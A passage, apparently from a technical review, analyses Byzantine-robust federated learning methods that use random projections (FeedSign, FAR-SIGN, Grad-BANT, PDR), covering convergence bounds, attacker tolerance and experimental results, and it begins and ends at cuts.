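Here L bounds the curvature of the loss, and r is the effective rank, the sum of the curvatures in all directions divided by the largest one. The slope of the loss along z is normally distributed with standard deviation ‖∇F‖, so its absolute value averages √(2/π)‖∇F‖. A right vote lowers the loss by γ times the slope and a wrong vote raises it by the same amount, so averaging over the two gives a factor of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. The last term is the increase in loss due to curvature, which occurs whichever way the vote goes.

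The theorem uses the same p for all directions. But where the loss is nearly flat along z, a vote is almost as likely to be wrong as right, so no p below one half holds for every direction. The argument still works if p is an average that gives steep directions more weight.

Progress is guaranteed only until the last two terms balance, which happens at

‖∇F‖ = √(π/8) · γLr/(1 − 2p)

This error floor is twice as high with p = 0.25 as with perfect votes, and ten times as high with p = 0.45. Halving the learning rate halves the floor but slows training. If p exceeds one half, training increases the loss on average.

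Cai and colleagues then derive exponential convergence to an error floor, which they say a small learning rate can suppress. However, the learning rate cancels out of the floor in their final formula, because a loose step in the proof replaces ‖∇F‖ with the smaller quantity γ‖∇F‖². The bound for a single round does support their conclusion.

### How many attackers the vote tolerates

The p in this bound is the error of the whole vote, which depends on how often individual honest clients are right. Suppose there are 25 clients, 3 of them attackers that always vote the wrong way, and each honest client is right 55% of the time. Of the 22 honest votes, 12.1 are right and 9.9 are wrong on average, a margin of 2.2. The attackers subtract 3, so the expected margin is −0.8. If the honest clients' errors are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance that the vote is right:

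| Attackers among 25 | Expected margin | Vote is right | 1 − 2p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 69.4% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 61.5% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 52.8% | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 43.5% | −0.13 |

Three attackers, 12% of the clients, are enough to turn training around. More generally, if honest clients are right with probability q, the expected margin is (n − b)(2q − 1) − b. It is positive only if

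b/n < 1 − 1/(2q)

The tolerated share of attackers is one half when honest clients are always right, a third when they are right 75% of the time, and 9% when they are right 55% of the time. The share falls because honest clients that are often wrong largely cancel one another's votes, while the attackers' votes all count in the same direction.

Honest votes can be very noisy. Cai and colleagues measured how often the slope from a batch of 64 examples had a different sign from the slope on the full training set. For OPT-125M on SST-2, the sentiment task, the highest error rate was 49.68%. *Three Birds, One Stone* (Cai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 49.60% to plan a later version of the method. If every direction had that error rate, the vote could not tolerate even one constant attacker among a hundred clients. Without an attacker, a vote of five clients would be right only 50.75% of the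 time, and progress per round would be 1.5% of what perfect votes achieve. The effective accuracy is probably better than this, because the 49.68% came from a direction with a slope of only −0.33, where slopes of up to 100 are common, and such flat directions contribute little to training.

### What the attacker has to know

Bernstein and colleagues prove that majority voting converges with any Byzantine share α below one half. This is compatible with the 9% limit because they assume weaker attackers. Each attacker may multiply its own noisy gradient by any vector, but must choose that vector before seeing the gradient. The most harmful choice is to invert every sign. The attacker then votes wrong only as often as an honest client votes right, so the expected margin is (n − 2b)(2q − 1). With 3 attackers among 25 clients and q = 0.55, that is +1.9 instead of −0.8.

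Their convergence bound also assumes large batches and symmetric noise with a single peak. In it, the noise term grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2α), which is 7 for 3 attackers among 7 clients. Bernstein and colleagues tested this case by training ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet with 3 of 7 machines inverting their signs. The network still learned, although training became slightly unstable until they lowered the learning rate.

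Cai and colleagues' analysis mixes the two kinds of attacker. They give the probability of a wrong sign as e + β − eβ, where e is the honest error rate and β the Byzantine share. This formula treats every Byzantine vote as wrong, and in the example it gives 0.516. In their proof, however, Byzantine clients invert their own noisy signs, which gives 0.462. Training works only if the probability is below one half, so whether it works in the example depends on which attacker is assumed.

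An attacker has to know the right answer to be wrong every time, and it cannot reliably learn that answer from the other clients' votes. If the three attackers opposed the honest majority, they would also overturn some of its mistakes, and the final vote would be right 62% of the time. They could do more damage by using more data. With normally distributed noise, a client that is right 55% of the time would be right about 90% of the time if it used 100 times as many examples. An attacker with enough representative data can estimate the right answer this way and vote against it.

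Honest clients can also use larger batches. With 25 times as many examples per batch, their accuracy would rise from 55% to about 74%, and the tolerated share of constant attackers would rise from 9% to 32%. Each client would still send one bit but would do 25 times as much computation.

### When clients' data differ

Counting signs can move the model the wrong way even when every client is honest and has no sampling noise. Suppose the slope is 50 for one client and −1 for each of nine others. The average slope is 4.1, so the model should move backwards along z, but the clients vote nine to one to move it forwards. Bernstein and colleagues use the same numbers to show how lopsided noise can mislead signSGD.

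Cai and colleagues argue that FeedSign's floor does not depend on how much the clients' data differ, because the data do not appear in the formula. But the data affect p, which is 1 in this example. Moderate differences may be harmless. In tests on OPT-125M with unevenly divided data and no attackers, FeedSign matched or beat plain averaging on all seven tasks.

One remedy is to make the votes random, with probabilities that depend on the size of the slope. If slopes range from −50 to 50, a client with slope v can vote +1 with probability ½ + v/100. The expected margin is then the sum of the slopes divided by 50, which is 0.82 in the example and has the right sign. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) lists convergence rates for such methods when clients' data differ. The error of one method that sends one-bit messages in both directions shrinks like T^(−1/8),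 compared with T^(−1/4) for ordinary majority voting on identical data. Random votes also help attackers, because one attacker who always votes the wrong way would outweigh the expected margin of 0.82.

### Experiments with attackers

Cai and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125M with FeedSign and with ZO-FedSGD on eleven language tasks. There were five clients, one of them Byzantine in the attacked runs. The scores are accuracies, or F1 scores for SQuAD and DROP, where the model has to produce an answer:

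| Task | Before tuning | ZO-FedSGD, no attack | ZO-FedSGD, attacked | FeedSign, no attack | FeedSign, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 51.2 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 83.2 |
| RTE | 53.0 | 55.7 | 52.1 | 58.8 | 55.9 |
| CB | 48.2 | 66.7 | 66.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| BoolQ | 41.5 | 59.8 | 59.8 | 60.2 | 59.7 |
| WSC | 37.5 | 56.0 | 48.8 | 52.4 | 50.5 |
| WIC | 51.2 | 52.0 | 52.2 | 56.2 | 52.8 |
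| MultiRC | 49.7 | 55.1 | 53.9 | 60.7 | 55.5 |
| COPA | 69.0 | 63.2 | 64.8 | 60.6 | 66.4 |
| ReCoRD | 51.7 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 46.4 | 49.7 |
| SQuAD | 9.5 | 46.1 | 35.8 | 47.4 | 42.8 |
| DROP | 4.4 | 17.2 | 12.5 | 18.2 | 14.2 |

Under attack, FeedSign scores higher than ZO-FedSGD on ten of the eleven tasks and 0.1 points lower on BoolQ, but its lead exceeds two points only on SST-2, RTE and SQuAD. The COPA and ReCoRD results are weak evidence about robustness, because fine-tuning with either method made the model worse at both tasks. FeedSign can also lose more to the attack than ZO-FedSGD does, as on MultiRC, where its score drops by 5.2 points and ZO-FedSGD's by 1.2.

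For image classification, they trained the last layer of ViT-large, again with one Byzantine client among five. FeedSign clearly outperformed ZO-FedSGD on CIFAR-100, with 40.8% accuracy against 10.9%. On CIFAR-10 the accuracies were 91.9% and 83.9%, but this gap could be due to chance because the standard deviations were 6.7 and 9.8 points.

A larger test used ViT-base on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients and up to three attackers. ZO-FedSGD got gradually worse as the number of attackers increased. FeedSign tolerated one or two attackers, but three compromised its convergence. The margin calculation predicts this for constant attackers and honest clients that are right 55% of the time. The agreement may be a coincidence, since the accuracy of honest votes in this model is unknown. If the attackers inverted their own noisy signs, three of them would have left 76% of the original margin, and training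 should have slowed rather than failed.

The tests with five clients suggest the opposite. If one of the five always votes the wrong way, training should fail unless honest clients are right more than 62.5% of the time, yet the models learned. Either honest votes were fairly accurate where it mattered, or the attacker often voted the right way by mistake. Cai and colleagues say only that the attacker always sends a reversed sign, which fits both explanations.

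The comparison with ZO-FedSGD does not measure how much of the benefit comes from voting. The Byzantine client reversed its sign in FeedSign but sent only random numbers in ZO-FedSGD. ZO-FedSGD also takes a plain average, and each of its clients draws its own seed, so the Byzantine client adds noise along its own direction instead of opposing the honest clients along theirs. A better baseline would be the median of projected values along one shared direction, under the same attack. The median always has the same sign as the vote, so that comparison would isolate the effect of fixing the step length.

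### Averaging before taking the sign

Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, introduce FAR-SIGN, which reduces the noise in honest signs without larger batches. The server keeps a running average of the values each client has reported for each direction. Whenever a client reports, the server moves the model by a fixed amount according to the sign of that client's average. The model changes more slowly than the averages, so honest averages become accurate and their signs are eventually almost always right. FAR-SIGN is guaranteed to converge if every client reports on all d coordinates and fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. The proof assumes that all honest clients have the same loss.

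This approach needs the directions to repeat. If every round used a new random direction, the server would have only one value per client for each direction, which leaves nothing to average. FAR-SIGN therefore gives each client a fixed set of directions. If that set is all d coordinates, the server has to store n × d averages for n clients.

Paul and colleagues tested FAR-SIGN on MNIST with 12 Byzantine clients among 51 and a network of 79,510 parameters. Clients reported on 64 randomly chosen coordinates at a time. Accuracy was 89.6% without an attack and between 86.2% and 89.0% under four attacks. The best version of CyBeR-0 was within two points of FAR-SIGN in every case, and slightly ahead under the A Little Is Enough attack. FAR-SIGN reached 85% accuracy in 24 to 120 seconds, while the fastest version of CyBeR-0 took 417 to 604 seconds. Much of this speedup may come from the test set-up,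 because the CyBeR-0 versions expanded every client's values to full length before aggregating them, which the original method avoids. They also had to wait for reports from 25 groups of clients before each update.

*Three Birds, One Stone* modifies FeedSign so that all clients transmit their votes at the same moment. Their radio signals add up in the air, so the server receives only the total. This saves bandwidth and helps to hide individual votes. But a client transmitting at ten times the agreed amplitude would have its vote counted ten times, and the server could not identify that client from the total.

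## Projection with a trusted reference gradient (Grad-BANT)

CyBeR-0 and FeedSign compare clients with one another, so neither works when most clients are Byzantine. A server with some clean data of its own can instead compute a gradient on those data and check each client's message against it.

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, scored each client's gradient by how much a step along it would lower the loss on a few trusted examples, minus a penalty for the gradient's length. The server then averaged the highest-scoring gradients. In *Zeno++* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019), they replaced the change in loss with an approximation that takes less compute, based on the inner product of the client's gradient with the gradient on the trusted examples. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues (2025), in *Trial and Trust*, introduced Bant, which again uses the actual change in loss and weights clients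 in proportion to it. Shestakov and colleagues' Grad-BANT combines the inner product, the length penalty and the weights with random projection.

### One round

Let F₀ be the loss on the trusted data, g₀ its gradient at the current model, and L a bound on the curvature of F₀. All n clients start with a weight of 1/n. A round then has five steps:

1. The server draws a new S and sends the model and the seed to the clients.
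2. Honest client i sends yᵢ = Sgᵢ. A Byzantine client sends any k numbers, which it may choose after seeing S and the honest messages.
3. The server lifts each message separately and gives client i the score sᵢ = ⟨Sg₀, yᵢ⟩ − ½Lγ‖Sᵀyᵢ‖². The first part measures alignment with the trusted gradient, and the second penalises the length of the lifted message.
4. The server replaces negative scores with 0 and divides each score by the total, which gives every client a share. The client's new weight is 1 − β times its old weight plus β times its share. If no score is positive, every share is 1/n.
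5. The server multiplies each message with a positive score by the client's weight, adds up the results, lifts the sum and subtracts γ times it from θ.

With β = 1, the weights depend only on the current round. A smaller β protects honest clients that have an unlucky batch, but it also lets attackers keep weight they earned earlier. They can use that weight only in rounds when their score is positive.

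In the earlier example with four parameters, the honest clients sent (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 2), and the Byzantine client sent (−100, 100). Suppose the trusted gradient projects to (4, 2), with L = 1, γ = 0.1 and β = 1. The honest scores are 20.75, 20.7 and 15.35, while the Byzantine score is −200 − 1,000 = −1,200. The server ignores the Byzantine client, and its aggregate is about (4.09, 2.00). The honest average is (4, 2), and the trimmed mean gave (3.5, 2.5).

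### Why attackers can be in the majority

The score comes from a bound on the trusted loss. If the server followed client i alone, the loss after the step would satisfy

F₀(θ − γSᵀyᵢ) ≤ F₀(θ) − γ⟨g₀, Sᵀyᵢ⟩ + ½Lγ²‖Sᵀyᵢ‖² = F₀(θ) − γsᵢ

The last equality holds because ⟨g₀, Sᵀyᵢ⟩ = ⟨Sg₀, yᵢ⟩. A message with a positive score therefore lowers the trusted loss, whoever sent it. Shestakov and colleagues prove that the weighted sum has the same property, so the trusted loss never rises.

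This argument does not require an honest majority. Without trusted data, the server could mistake a Byzantine majority for the honest clients, but it can use the trusted gradient to decide which group to follow. The guarantee holds with only one honest client, although the guaranteed progress per round is proportional to the honest share of clients.

The guarantee allows the aggregate to be far from the honest average. In the example, the attacker could send (50, −20), which scores 160 − 145 = 15 and receives 21% of the weight. The aggregated values become about (13.7, −2.6), so the attacker reverses the movement along the second direction. The step still lowers the trusted loss because the first value is so large. An attacker can do harm wherever the trusted loss is nearly flat or differs from the honest loss, and how much harm depends on the quality of the trusted data.

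### The convergence theorem

In the analysis of CyBeR-0, the projection had to preserve vectors that attackers chose after seeing S. Grad-BANT avoids this difficulty, because any message with a positive score lowers the trusted loss. The proof needs only the following to hold in each round:

- Projection changes the inner product of g₀ with the honest average gradient by at most ε times the product of their lengths.
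- Projection increases the total squared length of the honest gradients by at most a factor of 1 + ε.
- S increases the squared length of any vector by at most a factor of ρ.

The gradients in the first two conditions are fixed before the server draws S, so the Johnson–Lindenstrauss property applies to them. The third condition covers all vectors at once, and for Gaussian directions ρ is about (1 + √(d/k))². The required k does not depend on d or n. It grows with log(T/δ)/ε², where T is the number of rounds and δ is the acceptable probability of failure. For Gaussian directions, the constants in the proof give 664 directions for 200 rounds with ε = 0.5 and δ = 5%.

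The theorem also needs two assumptions about the data. The honest spread is at most G² + B²‖∇F‖², where F is the honest loss, and the trusted gradient satisfies ‖g₀ − ∇F‖² ≤ η₀ + η₁‖∇F‖². Let a = 1 − η₁ − ε², which must be positive. If the learning rate γ is at most a/(2Lρ(1 + ε)(1 + B²)), then with probability at least 1 − δ

(1/T) Σ ‖∇F(θ_t)‖² ≤ 4n(F₀(θ₀) − F₀*)/(γβ(n − b)aT) + 2η₀/a + 2Lγρ(1 + ε)G²/a

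where F₀* is the lowest possible trusted loss. When k is much smaller than d, ρ is about d/k, so the largest permitted learning rate shrinks in proportion to k/d. An honest client's score shows why. Lifting makes its message about 1 + d/k times as long in squared length, and if γ is too large, the penalty exceeds the alignment and the server rejects the client.

The first term vanishes as training continues. The last term comes from differences between the clients' data and stays at G²/(1 + B²) if the server uses the largest permitted learning rate. A learning rate that falls as 1/√T removes it, leaving an unavoidable error of 2η₀/a. This does not contradict the lower bound of Allouah and colleagues, because their argument applies to a server that has only the clients' messages.

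The floor can still be high. If the trusted data come from one typical client, η₀ is about G² and the floor is at least 2G², even when nobody attacks. Gradient descent with a robust rule has a floor of 4κG², which is lower whenever κ is below ½. By this measure, trusted data help most when there are many attackers, and can do worse than a robust rule when there are few.

### Projections for large models

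For ResNet-18, the image classifier in the experiments, dense matrices for all the layers would take about 37 terabytes at k/d = 0.5. Shestakov and colleagues therefore use the Kronecker projection, a structured projection with two small random matrices per layer. For a layer with 1,000 × 1,000 weights and k = 250,000, the two small matrices have a million entries together, while a dense S would have 250 billion.

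Compressing and restoring a ResNet-18 gradient this way took 155 milliseconds on a CPU and used at most 92.5 MB of memory. Selecting random coordinates took 374 milliseconds and 603 MB, partly because that implementation handled the whole gradient as one vector. On a GPU, selecting random coordinates was the faster method.

This saving comes with more noise. For a square layer at k/d = 0.1, projecting with a Kronecker matrix and lifting back multiplies the gradient's squared length by about 17, compared with 11 for a dense Gaussian S. The high-probability theorem does not automatically cover structured projections. For these, Shestakov and colleagues prove a similar bound on the average outcome, which requires only that lifting is unbiased and that the lifted gradient's average squared length is bounded.

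Projecting each layer separately also lets the server use fewer directions for layers that contain little of the gradient. If 20 layers have equal shares of the squared length, keeping the same precision takes about 20 times as many directions as one projection of the whole gradient. If one layer has 90% of the squared length and the others share the rest equally, it takes about 3.4 times as many. The server has to know these shares in advance. On ResNet-18 gradients, an adaptive version with k/d = 0.24 preserved inner products about as well as the Gaussian Kronecker projection did with k/d = 0.5.

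### Label flipping by six of ten clients

Shestakov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 images for 200 rounds, with the data divided evenly among ten clients. They tuned each method separately and reported the highest test accuracy it reached. Each client ran about 62 optimiser steps per round, whereas the theorem assumes one exact gradient.

Six of the ten clients trained on flipped labels, and projected messages had k/d = 0.1. The accuracies in per cent were:

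| Server's rule | Clients send | No attack | Label flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | full gradients | 91.7 | 27.6 |
| Plain average | Gaussian projection | 88.0 | 24.7 |
| Plain average | sign flips and fast transform | 89.5 | 33.4 |
| Plain average | random coordinates | 89.7 | 31.5 |
| Grad-BANT | Gaussian projection | 89.6 | 83.8 |
| Grad-BANT | sign flips and fast transform | 89.3 | 83.0 |
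| Grad-BANT | random coordinates | 89.1 | 54.6 |

Projecting gradients to a tenth of their size did not usefully protect plain averaging. Its accuracy stayed between 25% and 33%, about the same as with full gradients. This is expected because lifting preserves the average gradient in expectation, and here that average follows the wrong labels. Grad-BANT's accuracy was 59 points higher than that of plain averaging with the same Gaussian projection, so the protection came from the trusted data and the scoring.

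Grad-BANT did 29 points worse with random coordinates than with a Gaussian projection, which Shestakov and colleagues attribute to distorted inner products. The score uses the inner product of a client's gradient with the trusted one, and the errors given earlier for ResNet-18 are errors in this inner product. With random coordinates, the average error is 1.85 times the product of the two gradients' lengths. This is more than the largest possible value of the true inner product, so the server often gets badly wrong scores.

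That may not be the full explanation. Random coordinates mainly distort the lengths of gradients, not their angles. All clients use the same coordinates in a round. If the distortion lengthens all their gradients by the same factor, every score grows by that factor, and the signs and shares of the scores do not change. To change them, the distortion would have to affect honest and Byzantine gradients differently, but the measurements covered only honest ones. Counting how often a client with flipped labels gets a positive score would test the explanation directly.

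With Gaussian or similar ±1 entries, Grad-BANT's accuracy under label flipping hardly depended on k, staying between 85.3% and 86.8% for five values of k/d from 0.1 to 0.9. Differences of two points mean little, since this series gives 85.7% for k/d = 0.1 and the main comparison gives 83.8%. The model needed 57 rounds to reach 80% accuracy with k/d = 0.5 and 71 rounds with 0.1. The theorem's limit on the learning rate is three times smaller with 0.1, so the slowdown was much milder than the worst case. By then, each client had sent the equivalent of 28.5 full gradients with k/d = 0.5 and 7.1 with 0.1.

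### Other attacks

The next table compares Grad-BANT at k/d = 0.5 with three methods that also weight clients by trust scores but use full gradients. These three methods appear to be Bant and two of its variants. All numbers except the number of attackers are accuracies in per cent.

| Attack | Byzantine clients of 10 | Plain average | Trust scores, full gradients | Grad-BANT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
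| None | 0 | 91.7 | 86.8–92.2 | 91.0 |
| Label flipping | 6 | 27.6 | 86.3–88.7 | 86.2 |
| Sign flipping | 6 | 33.1 | 86.0–87.7 | 87.8 |
| Inner product manipulation | 7 | 10.0 | 63.0–70.0 | 82.7 |
| Random gradients | 4 | 13.2 | 85.7–90.1 | 62.0 |
| A Little Is Enough | 6 | 14.5 | 86.5–90.3 | 53.9 |

Grad-BANT's best result is under inner product manipulation, where its accuracy of 82.7% is at least 12 points higher than that of any other method. This figure may be low by chance, since the other four values of k/d gave between 85.4% and 87.5%. Compressed methods without trusted data, such as RoSDHB by Gupta and colleagues, reached only 15% to 33% when six clients flipped labels.

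Grad-BANT defends poorly against random gradients and A Little Is Enough. With four clients sending random gradients, its accuracy is 24 to 28 points below that of the methods with full gradients, and with six it drops further, to 53.4%. Under A Little Is Enough, the gap is 33 to 36 points.

The linear score may be responsible, because a random vector has a positive inner product with the trusted gradient half the time, and then only the length penalty can exclude it. The penalty depends on L, which the server can only guess for a neural network. The small shifts in A Little Is Enough probably also leave its messages well aligned with the trusted gradient. Bant needs no estimate of L, because it takes a trial step with each client's gradient and measures the trusted loss afterwards.

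Projection could also be the cause, because it makes chance alignments larger. At k/d = 0.5, a dense Gaussian projection typically makes the inner product of a random gradient with the trusted one about 1.7 times as large. Running Grad-BANT on full gradients would separate the two explanations, but Shestakov and colleagues do not report such a run. The runs with k/d = 0.9 are the closest substitute, but they did not include either of these attacks. Even at that ratio, a gradient lifted back after a Gaussian projection has roughly twice the squared length of the original.

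The results for sign flipping also need caution. Shestakov and colleagues report 89.1% for centred clipping with bucketing, a robust rule without trusted data, although six of the ten clients reversed their gradients. Molodtsov and colleagues had reported 8.9% for the same rule, network and share of attackers. The lower figure is far more plausible when most clients reverse their gradients.

### What the trusted data must contain

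Shestakov and colleagues varied the trusted data under label flipping by six clients, with k/d = 0.5 and 100 rounds. They also trained the network on the trusted data alone, without any clients. The accuracies in per cent were:

| Trusted images | Highest | After last round | Highest without clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 84.4 | 68.3 | 28.7 |
| 500 | 84.1 | 67.4 | 43.9 |
| 1,000 | 83.9 | 62.2 | 54.2 |
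| 1,500 | 84.0 | 83.5 | 60.9 |
| 2,000 | 83.8 | 83.8 | 65.3 |
| 1,500, greyscale | 83.1 | 83.1 | – |
| 1,500, strongly altered | 76.1 | 76.1 | – |
| 1,500, 5 of 10 classes | 82.8 | 63.6 | – |
| 1,500, 2 of 10 classes | 16.0 | 10.2 | – |

With 100 trusted images, the model reached 84% accuracy, far higher than it could by training on those images alone. But with 1,000 images or fewer, accuracy had fallen 16 to 22 points by the last round. A server would have to stop training before this drop, with only the trusted images to judge when. The trusted data also have to cover the task. Training failed when they included only two of the ten classes, because the server could not recognise useful gradients for the other eight.

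Differences between the clients' data also reduced accuracy. With the most uneven split tested, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 84.2% without an attack, from 86.2% to 74.2% under label flipping and from 82.7% to 66.9% under inner product manipulation. An honest client with unusual data may send a gradient that points away from the trusted one, and the server then ignores it as it would an attacker's.

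Trusted data alone does not make a method withstand a majority of Byzantine clients. *FLTrust* (2020) also has the server collect a small clean dataset, but in Shestakov and colleagues' tests it reached only about 10% under the random gradients, A Little Is Enough and inner product manipulation attacks.

Collecting representative data can also defeat the purpose of federated learning. Molodtsov and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that the server has a sample of every client's data, which clients may be unwilling or forbidden to share. Xie and colleagues suggest getting the data from a trusted third party, or from a few trusted clients that add noise to their examples before uploading them. Public data are sometimes enough. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a model on heart recordings from five hospitals, using 100 public recordings as the trusted data. When three of the hospitals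 sent random gradients, the model trained with Bant still detected atrial fibrillation almost as well as without an attack.

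## Using random projections only to score clients

In CyBeR-0, FeedSign and Grad-BANT, clients send short messages computed from random projections. In another group of methods, clients send full gradients and the server projects them to short vectors. The server compares these vectors to decide how much weight to give each client, then averages the full gradients with those weights.

Using random projections only to score clients saves no communication, and attackers can still change the model in all d dimensions. It does save the server time, because short vectors take less work to compare than long ones. It also avoids the random error that lifting adds to training, so the server does not have to reduce its learning rate to compensate.

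### Projected Dimensionality Reduction

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, propose a simple version called Projected Dimensionality Reduction (PDR). A round has four steps:

1. Honest clients send their full gradients. A Byzantine client sends any d numbers it likes.
2. Once all the gradients have arrived, the server draws a projection matrix S and computes the short vector Sgᵢ for each client.
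3. The server runs a robust rule on the short vectors and notes the weight αᵢ that the rule gives each client. The weights are never negative and add up to 1.
4. The server computes the weighted average of the full gradients, α₁g₁ + … + αₙgₙ, and subtracts γ times it from θ.

Krum fits this scheme because it gives one client a weight of 1 and all others 0. The geometric median also fits, because servers usually approximate it by repeatedly averaging the vectors, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the current estimate. The server then applies the final weights to the full gradients.

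The trimmed mean does not fit this approach because it may keep a client's value in one coordinate and discard it in another, which leaves no single weight for that client. Zuo and colleagues add that projection mixes the coordinates and so destroys the information about individual coordinates that trimming relies on. They include Bulyan, although its final trimming step does not fit either.

### How many directions the server needs

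The weights depend on S, so nobody can tell in advance which weighted average the rule will produce. The proof therefore needs S to preserve the length of every combination of the n gradients, which is more than preserving the distances between them. With probability at least 1 − δ, S changes all these squared lengths by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε if

k ≥ (18/ε²) · (n + 2 ln(2/δ))

For 20 clients, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the server needs 72 × (20 + 10.6), or about 2,200 directions. This number does not depend on how many parameters the model has. To cover 100 rounds with the same overall chance of failure, the server needs about 2,900 directions.

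The difference between the aggregate and the honest average is a combination of the gradients, so S roughly preserves its length. By the same argument as for CyBeR-0, the robustness constant becomes κ(1 + ε)/(1 − ε), which is three times κ for ε = 0.5. Reducing the factor to 1.22 requires ε = 0.1, which for 20 clients means about 55,000 directions.

The proof for CyBeR-0 needed S to preserve vectors that attackers choose after seeing S. PDR draws S after the gradients are fixed, so its argument doesn't have this gap.

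The condition on k is also conservative. With 20 clients and 2,200 Gaussian directions, a standard estimate for random matrices gives a distortion of about 20%, which raises κ by about half. Krum needs even fewer directions because it always outputs one of the n gradients, so S has to preserve only the lengths of the 20 differences between the individual gradients and the honest average. For the same ε and δ, fewer than 200 Gaussian directions are enough.

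Zuo and colleagues then bound the average squared gradient of the loss F over T rounds. Sampling noise has a variance of at most σ², each honest client's full gradient lies within ζ of the gradient of F, and the learning rate γ is at most 1/L, where L bounds the curvature. The bound is

2(F(θ₀) − F(θ_T))/(γT) + 4c · (b/n) · (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) · (σ² + 2ζ²) + 2(σ² + ζ²)

Here c is the constant for which the robust rule's squared error is at most c · b/n times the largest expected squared distance between two honest gradients.

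Projection affects only the middle term. The last term remains even without attackers, because the proof bounds the error of the honest average by the error of a typical single client, ignoring how errors cancel between clients. The theorem is therefore of little use for judging how good the final model is. It is more useful as evidence that projection adds little to the error the rule already has.

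For Krum and the geometric median, c is not a constant either. In the earlier example where the honest clients split evenly between −1 and +1, a single Byzantine client makes both rules output +1. The squared error is then 1 however many clients there are, so c must be at least n/4.

### Why the directions must stay secret

These guarantees hold only if the gradients do not depend on S. A Byzantine client that knows S before it sends its message can add to it a vector v for which Sv = 0. Adding v does not affect the server's comparison, but the average still includes v in full.

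The earlier model with four parameters shows how this works. The two directions were ½(1, 1, 1, 1) and ½(1, 1, −1, −1), and the honest clients' projected values were (4, 3), (5, 1) and (3, 2). The vector (1, −1, −1, 1) is perpendicular to both directions. The attacker adds 1,000 times this vector to the honest average, (4, 2, 0, 2), and sends

(1004, −998, −1000, 1002)

The attacker's projected values are (4, 2), equal to the honest clients' average. Krum adds up each client's squared distances to its two nearest neighbours, which gives 3, 7 and 3 for the honest clients and 2 for the attacker. Krum therefore selects the attacker, and the server applies the attacker's full vector to the model.

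If clients trained on projected values, the same attacker could send only the two numbers 4 and 2. Lifting would turn them into (3, 3, 1, 1), the update the honest average would produce. Components perpendicular to the directions never reach the server, so the directions can be public, as they must be for every client to compute its message.

In a large model, almost any attack can hide in this way. The attacker takes the vector it wants to add and subtracts its component in the span of the k directions. With 11 million parameters and 4,096 directions, this rotates the vector by only about 1°. By contrast, if a client can send only projected values, even its best available update is nearly perpendicular to the one it wants.

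PDR avoids the problem because the server draws S after the gradients have arrived. The server can safely publish S afterwards if it uses a new one in the next round. Zuo and colleagues say that the server "can" redraw S each round, but their theorem for T rounds requires it. If the server reuses S, the model depends on S after the first round, and so do the honest gradients. Attackers could also learn about S from the updates. With Krum, for example, each update equals one client's gradient, so an attacker that sees all the gradients learns which client had the best score.

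The secrecy of S is an additional assumption about the attacker. Chen, Su and Xu's 2017 analysis of Byzantine gradient descent allows attackers to know even the server's random bits. PDR has no guarantee against such an attacker, whereas Krum on full gradients keeps its guarantee because it uses no randomness. The assumption seems reasonable for an honest server with a good random number generator, but it would fail if the server derived S from a seed it shares with the clients, as in CyBeR-0.

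Keeping S secret does not make the rule more robust than it is on full gradients. The projected distances approximate the true ones, so a message that gets past Krum on full gradients will usually get past the projected version too. This includes the attack that puts the whole √d leeway into a single parameter.

### Accuracy and speed in tests

Zuo and colleagues tested PDR for 100 rounds with k = 4,096 and image data divided unevenly among 50 clients. They combined PDR with Krum, Bulyan, the geometric median and maximum correntropy aggregation (MCA), which gives distant vectors less weight. The table shows their results on CIFAR-100 with 30% Byzantine clients and moderately uneven data. Each cell gives the result for full gradients first, then for PDR. Accuracies are the highest reached, in per cent. Times are the server's seconds per aggregation under the random-gradient attack.

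| Rule | Random gradients | Sign flipping | A Little Is Enough | Fall of Empires | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 32.0 / 35.5 | 29.9 / 32.5 | 31.0 / 34.6 | 29.3 / 30.1 | 8.24 / 0.07 |
| Bulyan | 54.3 / 51.9 | 54.7 / 51.0 | 54.1 / 50.7 | 27.3 / 28.5 | 8.41 / 0.10 |
| Geometric median | 58.5 / 58.5 | 21.6 / 27.0 | 58.3 / 58.0 | failed / failed | 0.92 / 0.16 |
| MCA | 58.3 / 58.3 | failed / failed | 58.4 / 58.3 | 56.7 / 56.5 | 0.37 / 0.14 |

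For the geometric median and MCA, PDR gives almost the same accuracy as full gradients in most cases. In these tests and in similar ones on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, training with PDR failed to converge in exactly the same cases as training with full gradients.

Bulyan loses accuracy more consistently. With 30% attackers, it did worse with PDR in 10 of 11 comparisons on CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, by up to 7.3 points. With 10% attackers, it never lost more than 1.2 points. Bulyan's trimming step may be responsible. Bulyan's guarantee also doesn't cover 15 attackers among 50 clients, since it requires at least 4b + 3 clients when b of them are attackers.

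Krum's gains in the table may be due to chance. Zuo and colleagues tested nine versions of PDR with Krum on CIFAR-10, varying only the number of directions and the sparsity of S. Accuracy ranged from 65.8% to 71.7% with no clear trend. Versions with 1,024 directions did about as well as those with 4,096, although 1,024 directions are too few to meet the condition on k for 50 clients at any ε below 1. This is consistent with the calculation that Krum needs far fewer directions than the condition requires.

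All the attacks had a fixed strength and none used knowledge of S, so the experiments do not test what happens if the directions leak.

### An exact alternative

PDR made Krum about 110 times as fast and the geometric median nearly six times as fast. The gain for Krum probably comes more from how the two versions were programmed than from random projection.

The server can get all the distances exactly from a table of the inner products between clients' gradients, because

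‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² = ⟨gᵢ, gᵢ⟩ − 2⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ + ⟨gⱼ, gⱼ⟩

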